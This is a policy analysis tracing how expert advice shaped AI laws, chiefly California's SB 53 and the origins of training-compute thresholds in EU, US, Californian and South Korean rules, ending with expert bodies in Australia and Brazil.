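Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made developers write safety protocols before training a very large model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but wrote that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

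That month he asked three people to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and scholars from their institutions did much of the writing. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sets out principles for legislators and takes no position on any bill.

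SB 53 was already moving through the legislature while the group worked:

- **7 January 2025:** Wiener introduced the bill. He amended it on 27 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).
- **18 March:** The group published a draft report, which drew more than 60 responses.
- **28 May:** The Senate passed the bill.
- **17 June:** The group published its final report.
- **8 July:** Wiener added published safety protocols, a report on each new model, and incident reporting.
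- **16 July:** An Assembly committee considered further amendments, including yearly audits from 2030.
- **5 September:** New amendments removed the audits and narrowed many other duties.
- **12 September:** The Assembly passed the bill, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025).
- **29 September:** SB 53 became law with Newsom's signature.

### The bill, the report and the law

The table compares the bill before the group had published its final report, the report itself, and the law.

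| Subject | Bill in March 2025 | Report in June 2025 | Law in September 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | None | Developers should disclose risks, safeguards, security practices and test results | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | Added after the report |
| Third-party assessment | None | Outside assessment is "essential", and researchers who do it need legal protection | Large developers must explain how they approach using outside assessors, but need not hire any | The report favoured more than the law contains |
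| Incident reporting | None | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, and narrow at first | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public may also report. | Added after the report |
| Whistleblower protection | Protection for reporting "critical risks", and an anonymous channel inside the company | Legislators should consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law | Protection for employees whose job is to manage the relevant risks | In the bill first |
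| Covered developer | Apparently one that had spent $100 million on computing power | Avoid generic tests of company size, and do not rely on training computation alone | Basic duties above 10^26 operations of training computation, and fuller duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Partly against the report |

Whistleblower protection cannot have come from the group's published advice. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the version of the bill from 5 March, almost two weeks before the draft report. That version already protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing in April, describes much the same bill. Both provisions had also been in SB 1047. The group's report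 had little influence on CalCompute, because the group treated public funding for computing power as outside its scope.

The working group is more likely to have shaped the law's requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Wiener could have taken both ideas from the group's March draft, which already had chapters on transparency and incident reporting, but he waited for the final version. He may have found it easier to get a modest bill through the Senate first. The delay also suggests that he wanted the group's authority as well as its ideas.

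The March definition of a covered developer is harder to establish. In July, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, was still criticizing a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, although Wiener had already replaced it with 10^26 operations. SB 1047 had also used the 10^26 figure.

### Wording that came from the report

Some passages in the legislation resemble the report too closely for coincidence. Bommasani and colleagues suggested asking of any threshold how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The July bill would have required the Attorney General to consider almost the same three things when revising the definition of a covered developer, and the final law gives those instructions to a different department. This is good evidence that the group influenced the text, although the passage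 guides officials and requires nothing of companies.

A second match between the group's recommendations and the July bill, on outside testing, would have mattered more to developers. The group wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had before a model's release, whether the developer was paying them, and whether they were free to speak. The July bill would have required large developers to publish the time and extent of that access, whether the testers were independent, and any restrictions on what they could disclose. The law requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by naming an evaluator and describing the work in general terms, without disclosing how much time the evaluator had or whether they had signed a confidentiality agreement.

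Drafters also copied several of the group's principles into the findings, the opening statements in which the legislature explains why it is acting. The group had named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments for transparency. The corresponding finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions whistleblower protections and information sharing, but the drafters cut third-party evaluations, which the law does not require.

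### How much the credit proves

One finding states that the group "recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Another states that the group's report and testimony at legislative hearings reflect advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. Neither finding connects the group to a particular duty, so under the reasons test they prove little more than that the legislature wanted to be associated with the group.

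Supporters of the bill made stronger claims. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, announced that the July amendments would codify the working group's recommendations. After the legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *What They Are Saying* that the bill "enacts recommendations" of some of the world's leading AI experts. These statements were part of a campaign to get the bill signed by the governor, who had chosen the experts.

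The most useful record is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the July hearing. It quotes particular passages from the report and then describes the amendments that they supported. It does this for at least four changes:

- Developers would have to state the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous.
- The state would publish a yearly, anonymised summary of incidents and whistleblower reports.
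- Developers would need more than $100 million in annual revenue to be covered.
- Independent auditors would check every year, from 2030, whether developers followed their own protocols.

The first two reached the law in some form. They are the clearest cases of an official record linking the group's advice to a change in the bill, though the committee may have decided what it wanted before finding the quotations.

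The revenue test shows why that possibility matters. The committee quoted the group's warning that training computation should serve at most as a first filter, and offered the revenue test in response. But shortly before that passage, the group had cautioned against generic tests based on company size, noting that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done. The committee took its $100 million figure from a proposal that the frontier AI developer Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. Legislators later raised the figure to $500 million.

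The legislature had a reasonable case for the test. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that an exemption for small businesses could make sense if the aim was to encourage start-ups, and the law still places some duties on smaller developers. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. But it does not have to publish a safety framework or its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the law's fines apply only to large developers. The group's advice supported more than one answer, and the committee quoted the part that supported its own, which is close to what Boswell calls substantiating use.

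Opponents also cited the report. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups complained that the bill diverged from the working group's findings. They quoted the report's caution about company size, its advice to disclose security weaknesses carefully, and its recommendation to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. The citations from both sides show that the report's name carries weight in the legislature, but not which side it persuaded.

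The committee's description of the bill changed as legislators scaled it back. In July its staff wrote that SB 53 incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the group. A second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says "some" recommendations and acknowledges that the deleted audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Its opening summary still repeats that the bill "seeks to implement" the report's recommendations, then lists the audits first among the provisions that legislators had cut or narrowed.

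### What the business groups asked for

According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Several changes closely match requests that the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had made in July.

| July bill | What the business groups wanted | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Protected contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk | No extension of the word "employee" to people who are not employees | Protects only employees |
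| Let the Attorney General redefine who was covered | No "unfettered or unchecked" power for the Attorney General | Gives a state department the power to recommend changes |
| Required the results of risk assessments and details of outside testing | A high-level summary, with existing model documentation accepted | Requires summaries, which can be part of a company's usual model documentation |
| Banned materially false or misleading statements about risk | A ban limited to intentional falsehoods | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
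| Counted harm from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A narrower definition of catastrophic risk | Counts harm from a single incident |

The evidence that lobbying shaped these changes holds up against rival explanations better than any evidence in the record of the working group's influence. The requests came before the changes, the text moved towards them, and the committee gave opposition as the reason. The group had not asked for any of these changes, although it had acknowledged that protecting contractors would cost companies more.

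The business groups did not get everything they wanted. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the law gives no such period. They also wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, but legislators put more weight on size by raising the revenue threshold. In September the groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it again.

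Their letters do not explain every cut either. The Chamber of Commerce's July letter did not mention the audits, which the committee was only then adding. Someone may have objected to them in August, in private or in a later letter. For *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, San Francisco Public Press reporters asked Wiener about the late amendments shortly after the bill passed, and he said he could not recall the details. A spokesperson for his office declined to tell them which people and organisations had been involved. The reporters then requested legislative records.

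One of the cuts narrowed the duty to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. In July, a company would have had to report any such access. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave the theft of sensitive technical details as an example of what companies would report. Under the law, a theft of the weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft on that ground before anyone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

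The group's advice does not settle whether this was a mistake. It recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because other reporting systems had collected so many minor reports that officials struggled to find the important ones. But it noted that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses. The theft of a model that nobody has misused yet is a near miss with unusually high stakes.

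### The governor's veto

Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would not veto, which probably explains why SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047. Unlike the earlier bill, SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require a shutdown mechanism. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

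The group's report cannot explain why Wiener dropped the most controversial parts of SB 1047, because he had already done so by March. It better explains why his new bill then grew. Wiener, whose last bill had failed for lack of evidence, could now point to experts whom Governor Newsom had chosen, and who recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Newsom could still have vetoed the bill, but rejecting his own experts' principles would have been awkward.

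The governor also stood to gain from the group. By convening it in the same month as the veto, he could reject a safety bill without appearing indifferent to safety. That would be a legitimising use of the group, and it would have worked whatever the experts later recommended. He may also have sincerely wanted advice, as the veto message said at some length.

Fear of another veto cannot explain all of SB 53. Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His experts also urged caution about limiting coverage this way. SB 53 has the same limit, and he signed it.

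### Rules that companies already followed

Much of the law describes what leading developers were already doing before the group met. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It cited its own safety policy and model documentation as examples, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches.

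Part of the group's role here was to bring industry practice into the legislature. To explain why the bill should mention capability thresholds, the committee quoted passages from the report that were themselves quotations from Google and OpenAI documents. Google had described an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to crossing its "high risk" threshold for biology. The duty to describe such thresholds therefore began as company practice and reached the statute through the experts' report, a fairly quick case of what Weiss calls enlightenment.

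Requiring frameworks by law still makes a difference, because a company can abandon a voluntary one when a competitor releases a better model. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their disclosures. But the state sets no minimum standard for a framework, so a developer can avoid a violation by promising less.

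New York offers a rough idea of what might have happened without the group. In 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, required safety frameworks and incident reports. The committee's analyses compare the two bills in detail. New York's bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. So legislators could cover the same main subjects, on stricter terms, without a governor's panel. The comparison also led the committee to add SB 53's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers, after it asked whether 15 days was too slow compared with New York's 72 hours. The group had not recommended any deadline.

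Despite New York's example, the group may still have mattered in California, where the governor had just vetoed a stricter bill. The committee also identified two features of SB 53 that the group had recommended and New York's bill lacked: a report on each newly released model, and internal channels for employees to report dangers. The channels are weaker evidence of the group's influence, since the March bill already had an anonymous one.

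### Who can change the definition

Both of Wiener's bills originally allowed the law to be updated without new legislation. SB 1047 would have created an expert Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the committee's analyses, the board would have worked with the agency to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, adopt regulations changing which models the law covered, and set standards for auditors. Its members would have helped make binding rules, whereas the working group could only write a report for legislators to consider. The veto ended the plan for a board, and SB 53 never revived it.

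The July version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a smaller power, to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation every year. The updated definition could have covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and the Attorney General would have had to ask the legislature for a new law if smaller ones became dangerous. The report by Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a mechanism for updating thresholds, and for replacing the measure itself if necessary, but had not named who should do it. Wiener's statement in the July analysis, however, described the Attorney General's power as one the report had recommended.

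The business groups objected that the Attorney General's office lacked expertise and that such decisions belonged to the legislature. The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, but can only send recommendations to the legislature.

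Suppose a wealthy developer finds a way to train a model that can help design biological weapons, using half the law's computation threshold. Under the July bill, the Attorney General could have extended the law to the company by regulation. Now the department has to notice the problem and recommend a lower threshold, both houses have to pass a bill, and the governor has to sign it. The company can lobby at each stage. This process has the advantage of keeping an important choice with elected politicians, but the group had warned that thresholds for AI would need frequent updating.

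### Whether to wait for evidence

Newsom's veto is part of a wider dispute about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that the first AI rules help people find and study the risks.

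The working group similarly wrote that evidence need not mean harm that has already happened. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do, and governments can also learn from simulations, from tests that try to make a model misbehave, and from the history of other technologies. The group discussed tobacco and fossil fuels at length, but said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. It also used the early internet as an example. Researchers had warned about its weak security for years before 1988, when a graduate student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. By then the insecure design was hard to replace.

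The working group concluded that governments often have to act under uncertainty and that the chance to set good rules early may not last. It recommended disclosure and incident reporting partly because both would produce evidence for later decisions. The group agreed more with Casper and his colleagues on this than with people who wanted to wait.

The timetable gives some support to both sides. California went a year without a frontier AI law after the veto, and the law it eventually passed was weaker than the vetoed bill. But the evidence changed during that year. Between the March draft and the final report, the group added new material on the risk that models could help novices build weapons, including Anthropic's decision in May to add safeguards to a new model because the company could not rule out that they were needed. The report gave legislators better information than they had from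 the arguments over SB 1047 alone.

In the final law, the legislature described the evidence of catastrophic risk from advanced AI more cautiously than the experts it credited. The experts wrote in June that the evidence had grown since their draft. In July, the bill's findings still cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks if developers were careless, but the final law states only that "there is concern".

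SB 53 may supply the missing evidence, but that depends on what is reported to the state. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, which could reveal dangers before a model's release. But the law keeps those summaries confidential, and most types of incident count only once somebody has been hurt. A year without reported incidents could therefore mean either that the models were safe or that the law did not require companies to report the warning signs.

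## Where did the computing thresholds in AI law come from?

Officials and legislators seem to have chosen most of the computing thresholds in AI law without a formal expert panel. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations appeared in a European Commission negotiating text, California reused a number from an earlier bill, and South Korean officials pointed to American practice. Outside experts may have influenced a lower threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. They also recommended raising the 10^25 threshold to 10^26, but it had not changed as of September 2026.

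### How to calculate training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Lawmakers count it in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

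For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose one company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and another trains a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data.

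| Model | Calculation | Training compute | EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 400 billion parameters | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above |

The AI Act presumes that the second model poses systemic risk, so its provider must notify the Commission and meet the extra requirements for such models. The first model's provider does not have these obligations unless the Commission individually designates that model as posing systemic risk.

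The estimate is fairly accurate for models of this kind. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, and got 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

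A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip could perform 300 trillion operations a second and ran at half that speed, training took about 10^23 operations.

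### Who chose each number

A numerical threshold is easier to trace through drafts than a requirement to test or document a model, but the earliest document that contains the number may not show who thought of it.

| Threshold | First documented use | What it does | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | US executive order, October 2023 | Required reports to the government | Unclear, though the White House issued it |
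| 10^25 | EU negotiating text, December 2023 | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | Commission officials put it in the text, but someone else may have suggested it |
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | Officials, with advice from outside experts |
| 10^26 | California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | Determines which developers the law covers | Legislators |
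| 10^26 | South Korean draft rules, September 2025 | Triggers safety duties | The science ministry |

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remained in other laws.

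The EU's figure of 10^25 appears in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated 6 December 2023, a few days before the Parliament and the Council reached a deal. That text marks changes from an earlier Commission version, so the figure may be slightly older. According to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*, France and Germany had opposed any regulation of general-purpose models because they feared for their own AI companies. The negotiators settled on light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. A threshold that few companies could reach probably made the compromise easier to accept.

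The Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre had advised on the Act since 2020 and could have suggested the 10^25 threshold. But their internal study of the technical questions in this chapter came too late to be its source. The Centre began that study, with two outside experts, only after the December deal, according to the editors' note in the study by Erben and colleagues.

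The legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected immediately to the 10^25 threshold, writing on 9 December 2023 that it was too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Legislators kept the figure, and less than two years later most of the pressure was to raise it.

Individual researchers also made the general case for regulating by compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute indicates a model's capabilities and risks. The paper came out in May 2024, after the American and European figures, so it cannot have been the source of either, although Heim, Koessler or others may have made the same argument to officials earlier.

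California's figure did not come from the governor's working group, because SB 1047 had used 10^26 before the governor convened the group.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In its notice of the draft decree, the science ministry set the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10^26 operations, as the law firm Cooley reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Companies whose systems exceed the threshold may have to plan for risks and protect users throughout the system's life.

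Chambers' *Korea releases draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the ministry wanted to balance global regulatory trends against conditions in the Korean industry. Officials cited the American 10^26 standard as an example of these trends. President Trump had revoked the federal order about eight months before the ministry released its draft, so South Korea may have copied a threshold that the US government, the first to use it, had already abandoned.

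Secondhand accounts of the Korean rule also show how easy it is to misstate such a threshold. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives it as 10^26 operations per second, which is a speed, while Cooley describes it as a cumulative total. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a rule written that way would apply to no one.

### The threshold that moved

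The 10^23 figure is the only one of the five for which officials published an earlier proposal, invited comments and then explained a change. It addresses a gap in the AI Act, where legislators defined a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, without saying how to check whether a model meets that definition. They added in a recital that a model with at least a billion parameters should qualify if its developer trained it on "a large amount of data", but did not specify how much.

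In April 2025 the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for models that generate text or images. In July the final guidelines raised it to 10^23. For a model with one billion parameters, this change raised what counts as "a large amount of data" roughly tenfold, from about 1.7 trillion tokens to about 17 trillion.

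Suppose a start-up trains a chatbot with one billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 operations. Under the April proposal, the Commission would have presumed the chatbot was a general-purpose model, and the start-up would then have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the July guidelines, it probably needs neither. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

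The Commission explained the change in a footnote. Several of the models it had used to choose 10^22 came from academics and non-profit groups, who had trained them only for research. It decided these models were not typical of those the Act was meant to cover. The eight examples in the final version range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, and only one is below 10^23.

The threshold's legal role also changed, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. In April the threshold created a presumption that a company could rebut. In July it became "an indicative criterion", which gives officials more room to judge each model by what it can do. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations.

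A pool of 15 outside experts may have contributed to these changes. The Joint Research Centre, working closely with the AI Office, ran the pool from September 2024 to June 2025 to advise on which models are general-purpose and which pose systemic risk. The experts also commented on the guidelines during the public consultation. The Commission credits the pool in the final text, alongside the public responses and "other experts".

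This credit is too general to show that the pool caused the move to 10^23. The Commission gave a specific reason for the change but did not say who had pointed out the problem with the research models. A pool member could have noticed it, but so could an official or a company that wanted to escape the rules.

### How the guidelines compare with the experts' advice

There is better evidence that the pool influenced how companies count operations. Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the pool, and the table compares their recommendations with the Commission's guidelines.

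| Question | The experts' recommendation | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations count towards 10^25? | Those that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters | The same, plus others that improve the model's capabilities |
| Do abandoned experiments count? | No | No |
| Does generating artificial training data count? | Generally no, although a recital in the Act suggests that it should | Yes, unless the data is publicly accessible |
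| How should companies estimate the total? | Report two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's design | Use any method they judge accurate to within 30% |
| When should they notify the Commission? | First when they commit the computing power, typically three to four weeks before training | Within two weeks of estimating, before the main training run, that the model will cross the line |

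The first row is the strongest sign of influence, because both documents use the phrase "directly contributing to parameter updates". The experts called the Code of Practice "upcoming", so they had probably written much of the study before the guidelines came out. But the study's editors at the Joint Research Centre thanked the AI Office for its input, so the phrase could have passed from officials to experts. The agreement on timing is weaker evidence, because legislators had already written in a recital that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

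The Commission disagreed with the experts about whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer generates 100 practice answers with an existing model and keeps the best 10 for training. Under the guidelines, the computation for all 100 counts if the data is not public. Erben and colleagues would normally have excluded this computation, partly because other developers could reuse the data and partly because auditors would struggle to identify it. The Commission followed the recital, which lists generating such data among the activities that count.

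It also rejected requiring two estimates. Comparing them would have helped officials spot a company that was undercounting, but honest companies would have had more paperwork.

### The advice to raise the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues considered compute the best available measure for predicting a model's capabilities before its release. A company can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. Compute is also closely related to cost, so the rules apply mainly to companies that can afford to comply.

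They also thought the connection between training computation and capability was weakening. Developers increasingly improve a model after the main stage of training, with relatively little extra computation. In one experiment they describe, additional training with about 2% of the original computation raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. Some models also perform better when they spend longer working on each question. That computation takes place after training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold.

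The connection between capability and danger is even weaker. For example, a model's ability to find security flaws is less dangerous once defenders have similar tools. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still don't understand well how capability relates to systemic risk. Another study from the same pool, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes counting a model's users, since a mistake in a widely used model can affect more people.

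Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommended keeping a compute threshold and raising it to 10^26. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 would also cover many older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the AI Office's future workload was very uncertain. Llama 3.1 would fall below the new threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach it.

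They also suggested reviewing the figure twice a year. The computation used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold that covers only the leading models at first will cover many ordinary ones two years later.

Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Suppose a model that can help someone build a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Two years later, better methods let another company train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24. If regulators want to watch only the most advanced models, the second model now matters little, and they should raise the threshold as the leading models take more computation to train. They should lower it if they want to cover every model that could help someone build such a weapon.

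The Act's wording supports the first reading, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise. But the second company's model does not become safer when others overtake it. Erben and colleagues recognised that science alone could not settle the threshold's purpose, and they based their recommendation partly on how many models the AI Office could examine. That is sensible, but it concerns the regulator's budget as much as the risk.

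In October, the Joint Research Centre's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) announced the pool's six studies, which were expected to inform policy. The editors said the studies represented neither the Commission's position nor their own.

### Who can change the numbers

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act. Article 51, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Under Article 97, it must first consult experts designated by each national government, who may be civil servants. The Parliament and the Council can then block the change. Neither article requires the Commission to consult the Scientific Panel, although the panel can advise on classifying models. A recital says that the AI Office should engage with scientists,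 industry and civil society when the threshold needs adjusting, but it creates no duty to answer them.

The Commission has even more freedom over the 10^23 figure, because it can amend or withdraw its own guidelines. It encourages the Scientific Panel to contribute to any review, but lists the panel alongside companies, national authorities and campaign groups.

In California only the legislature can change the threshold, although the Department of Technology must review it every year. South Korea's threshold is probably easier to change, because the government can revise it without amending the Act. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the drafts put the detailed 10^26 test and risk-based criteria in a notice subordinate to the decree. The ministry scheduled public sessions and consultations on the draft decree for September 2025, but that does not show whether it would have to consult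 anyone before changing the threshold later.

### Whether the EU was updating its threshold in late 2026

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments that September on plans to revise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the Code of Practice, was among the experts who supported a revision.

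In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and dozens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 in September, after that summer's amendments to the Act. It is unclear whether officials were working on an update in late 2026.

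If the Commission eventually chooses 10^26, as the experts recommended, that will be weak evidence that they persuaded it, because France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold and California and South Korea already use that number. A published explanation that relied on the experts' forecasts or their analysis of older models would be stronger evidence.

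## What became of expert advice in Australia, Brazil and the US federal government?

Of the three, only Brazil turned its experts' advice into a text that legislators passed. A commission of legal experts wrote most of an AI bill, and the Senate approved a version of it in December 2024. Australia asked an expert group for help with mandatory rules on high-risk AI, then decided in December 2025 not to adopt them. In the United States, the Trump administration left one federal panel on AI without members and another with no meetings scheduled. It negotiated with AI companies when it set up a voluntary review of new AI models in June 2026, and there is no sign that a panel helped set the terms.

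### Australia's temporary expert group

The Australian government set up its AI Expert Group in January 2024, while it was planning "mandatory guardrails", its name for binding duties on AI in high-risk settings. The Minister for Industry and Science's *New artificial intelligence expert group* names 12 members, including Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO. They were to advise the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on testing, transparency and accountability, and the department set their term to run from 2 February to 30 June.

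The Australian government already leaned towards binding rules before its temporary AI expert group met. The group's task was to help develop "options for mandatory guardrails", according to the terms of reference quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). Ed Husic, then the minister, expected the members to "steer the formation of mandatory guardrails", according to the Gradient Institute's *Govt appoints AI expert group*. Judged by this timing, the group could have influenced what the guardrails required, but it deserves little credit for the idea of making them mandatory.

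In September 2024, two months after the group's term ended, the government published a paper proposing ten guardrails and several ways to give them legal force, from amending existing laws to passing a new AI Act. The group probably influenced the paper, because the department had just spent five months taking its advice on the same subject. But the group advised officials directly, so it is hard to separate its contribution to any one guardrail from that of the officials.

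More than 300 responses followed, and industry warned that the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. On 2 December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan and said it would not proceed with the guardrails "at this time". Johnson reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025) that the decision gave business what it wanted, although the plan also partly met union demands. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025).

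The government's stated reason, quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI systems. According to the law firm Maddocks, the government said that feedback on the 2024 proposals had informed the plan.

This explanation is thin. Most of the established laws were already in force in September 2024, when the government thought high-risk AI needed ten more duties. The government could have explained which of the ten were unnecessary, or what it had learned from the consultation about their cost. Saying that feedback "informed" the plan neither identifies whose feedback it was nor answers the group that had helped prepare the proposals.

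The rivals test suggests that business influenced the change in policy. Companies objected after the government published the guardrails, and the government then adopted their position in full. But a new minister had also replaced Husic, and he may have wanted a different policy anyway.

If the expert group had persuaded the department to include a particular safety test in the guardrails, that would have been instrumental use, but no company would have to run the test. A study could therefore find a great deal of influence if it compared the group's advice with the September 2024 paper, but it would find none if it used Australian law instead.

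### Brazil's commission of jurists

Brazil's Congress had several AI bills before it in 2022, when Rodrigo Pacheco, the president of the Senate, created a commission of jurists to draft a text to replace them. The commission delivered its final report on 6 December 2022, according to minutes published by the Senado Federal (2022). Pacheco introduced Bill 2338 in 2023.

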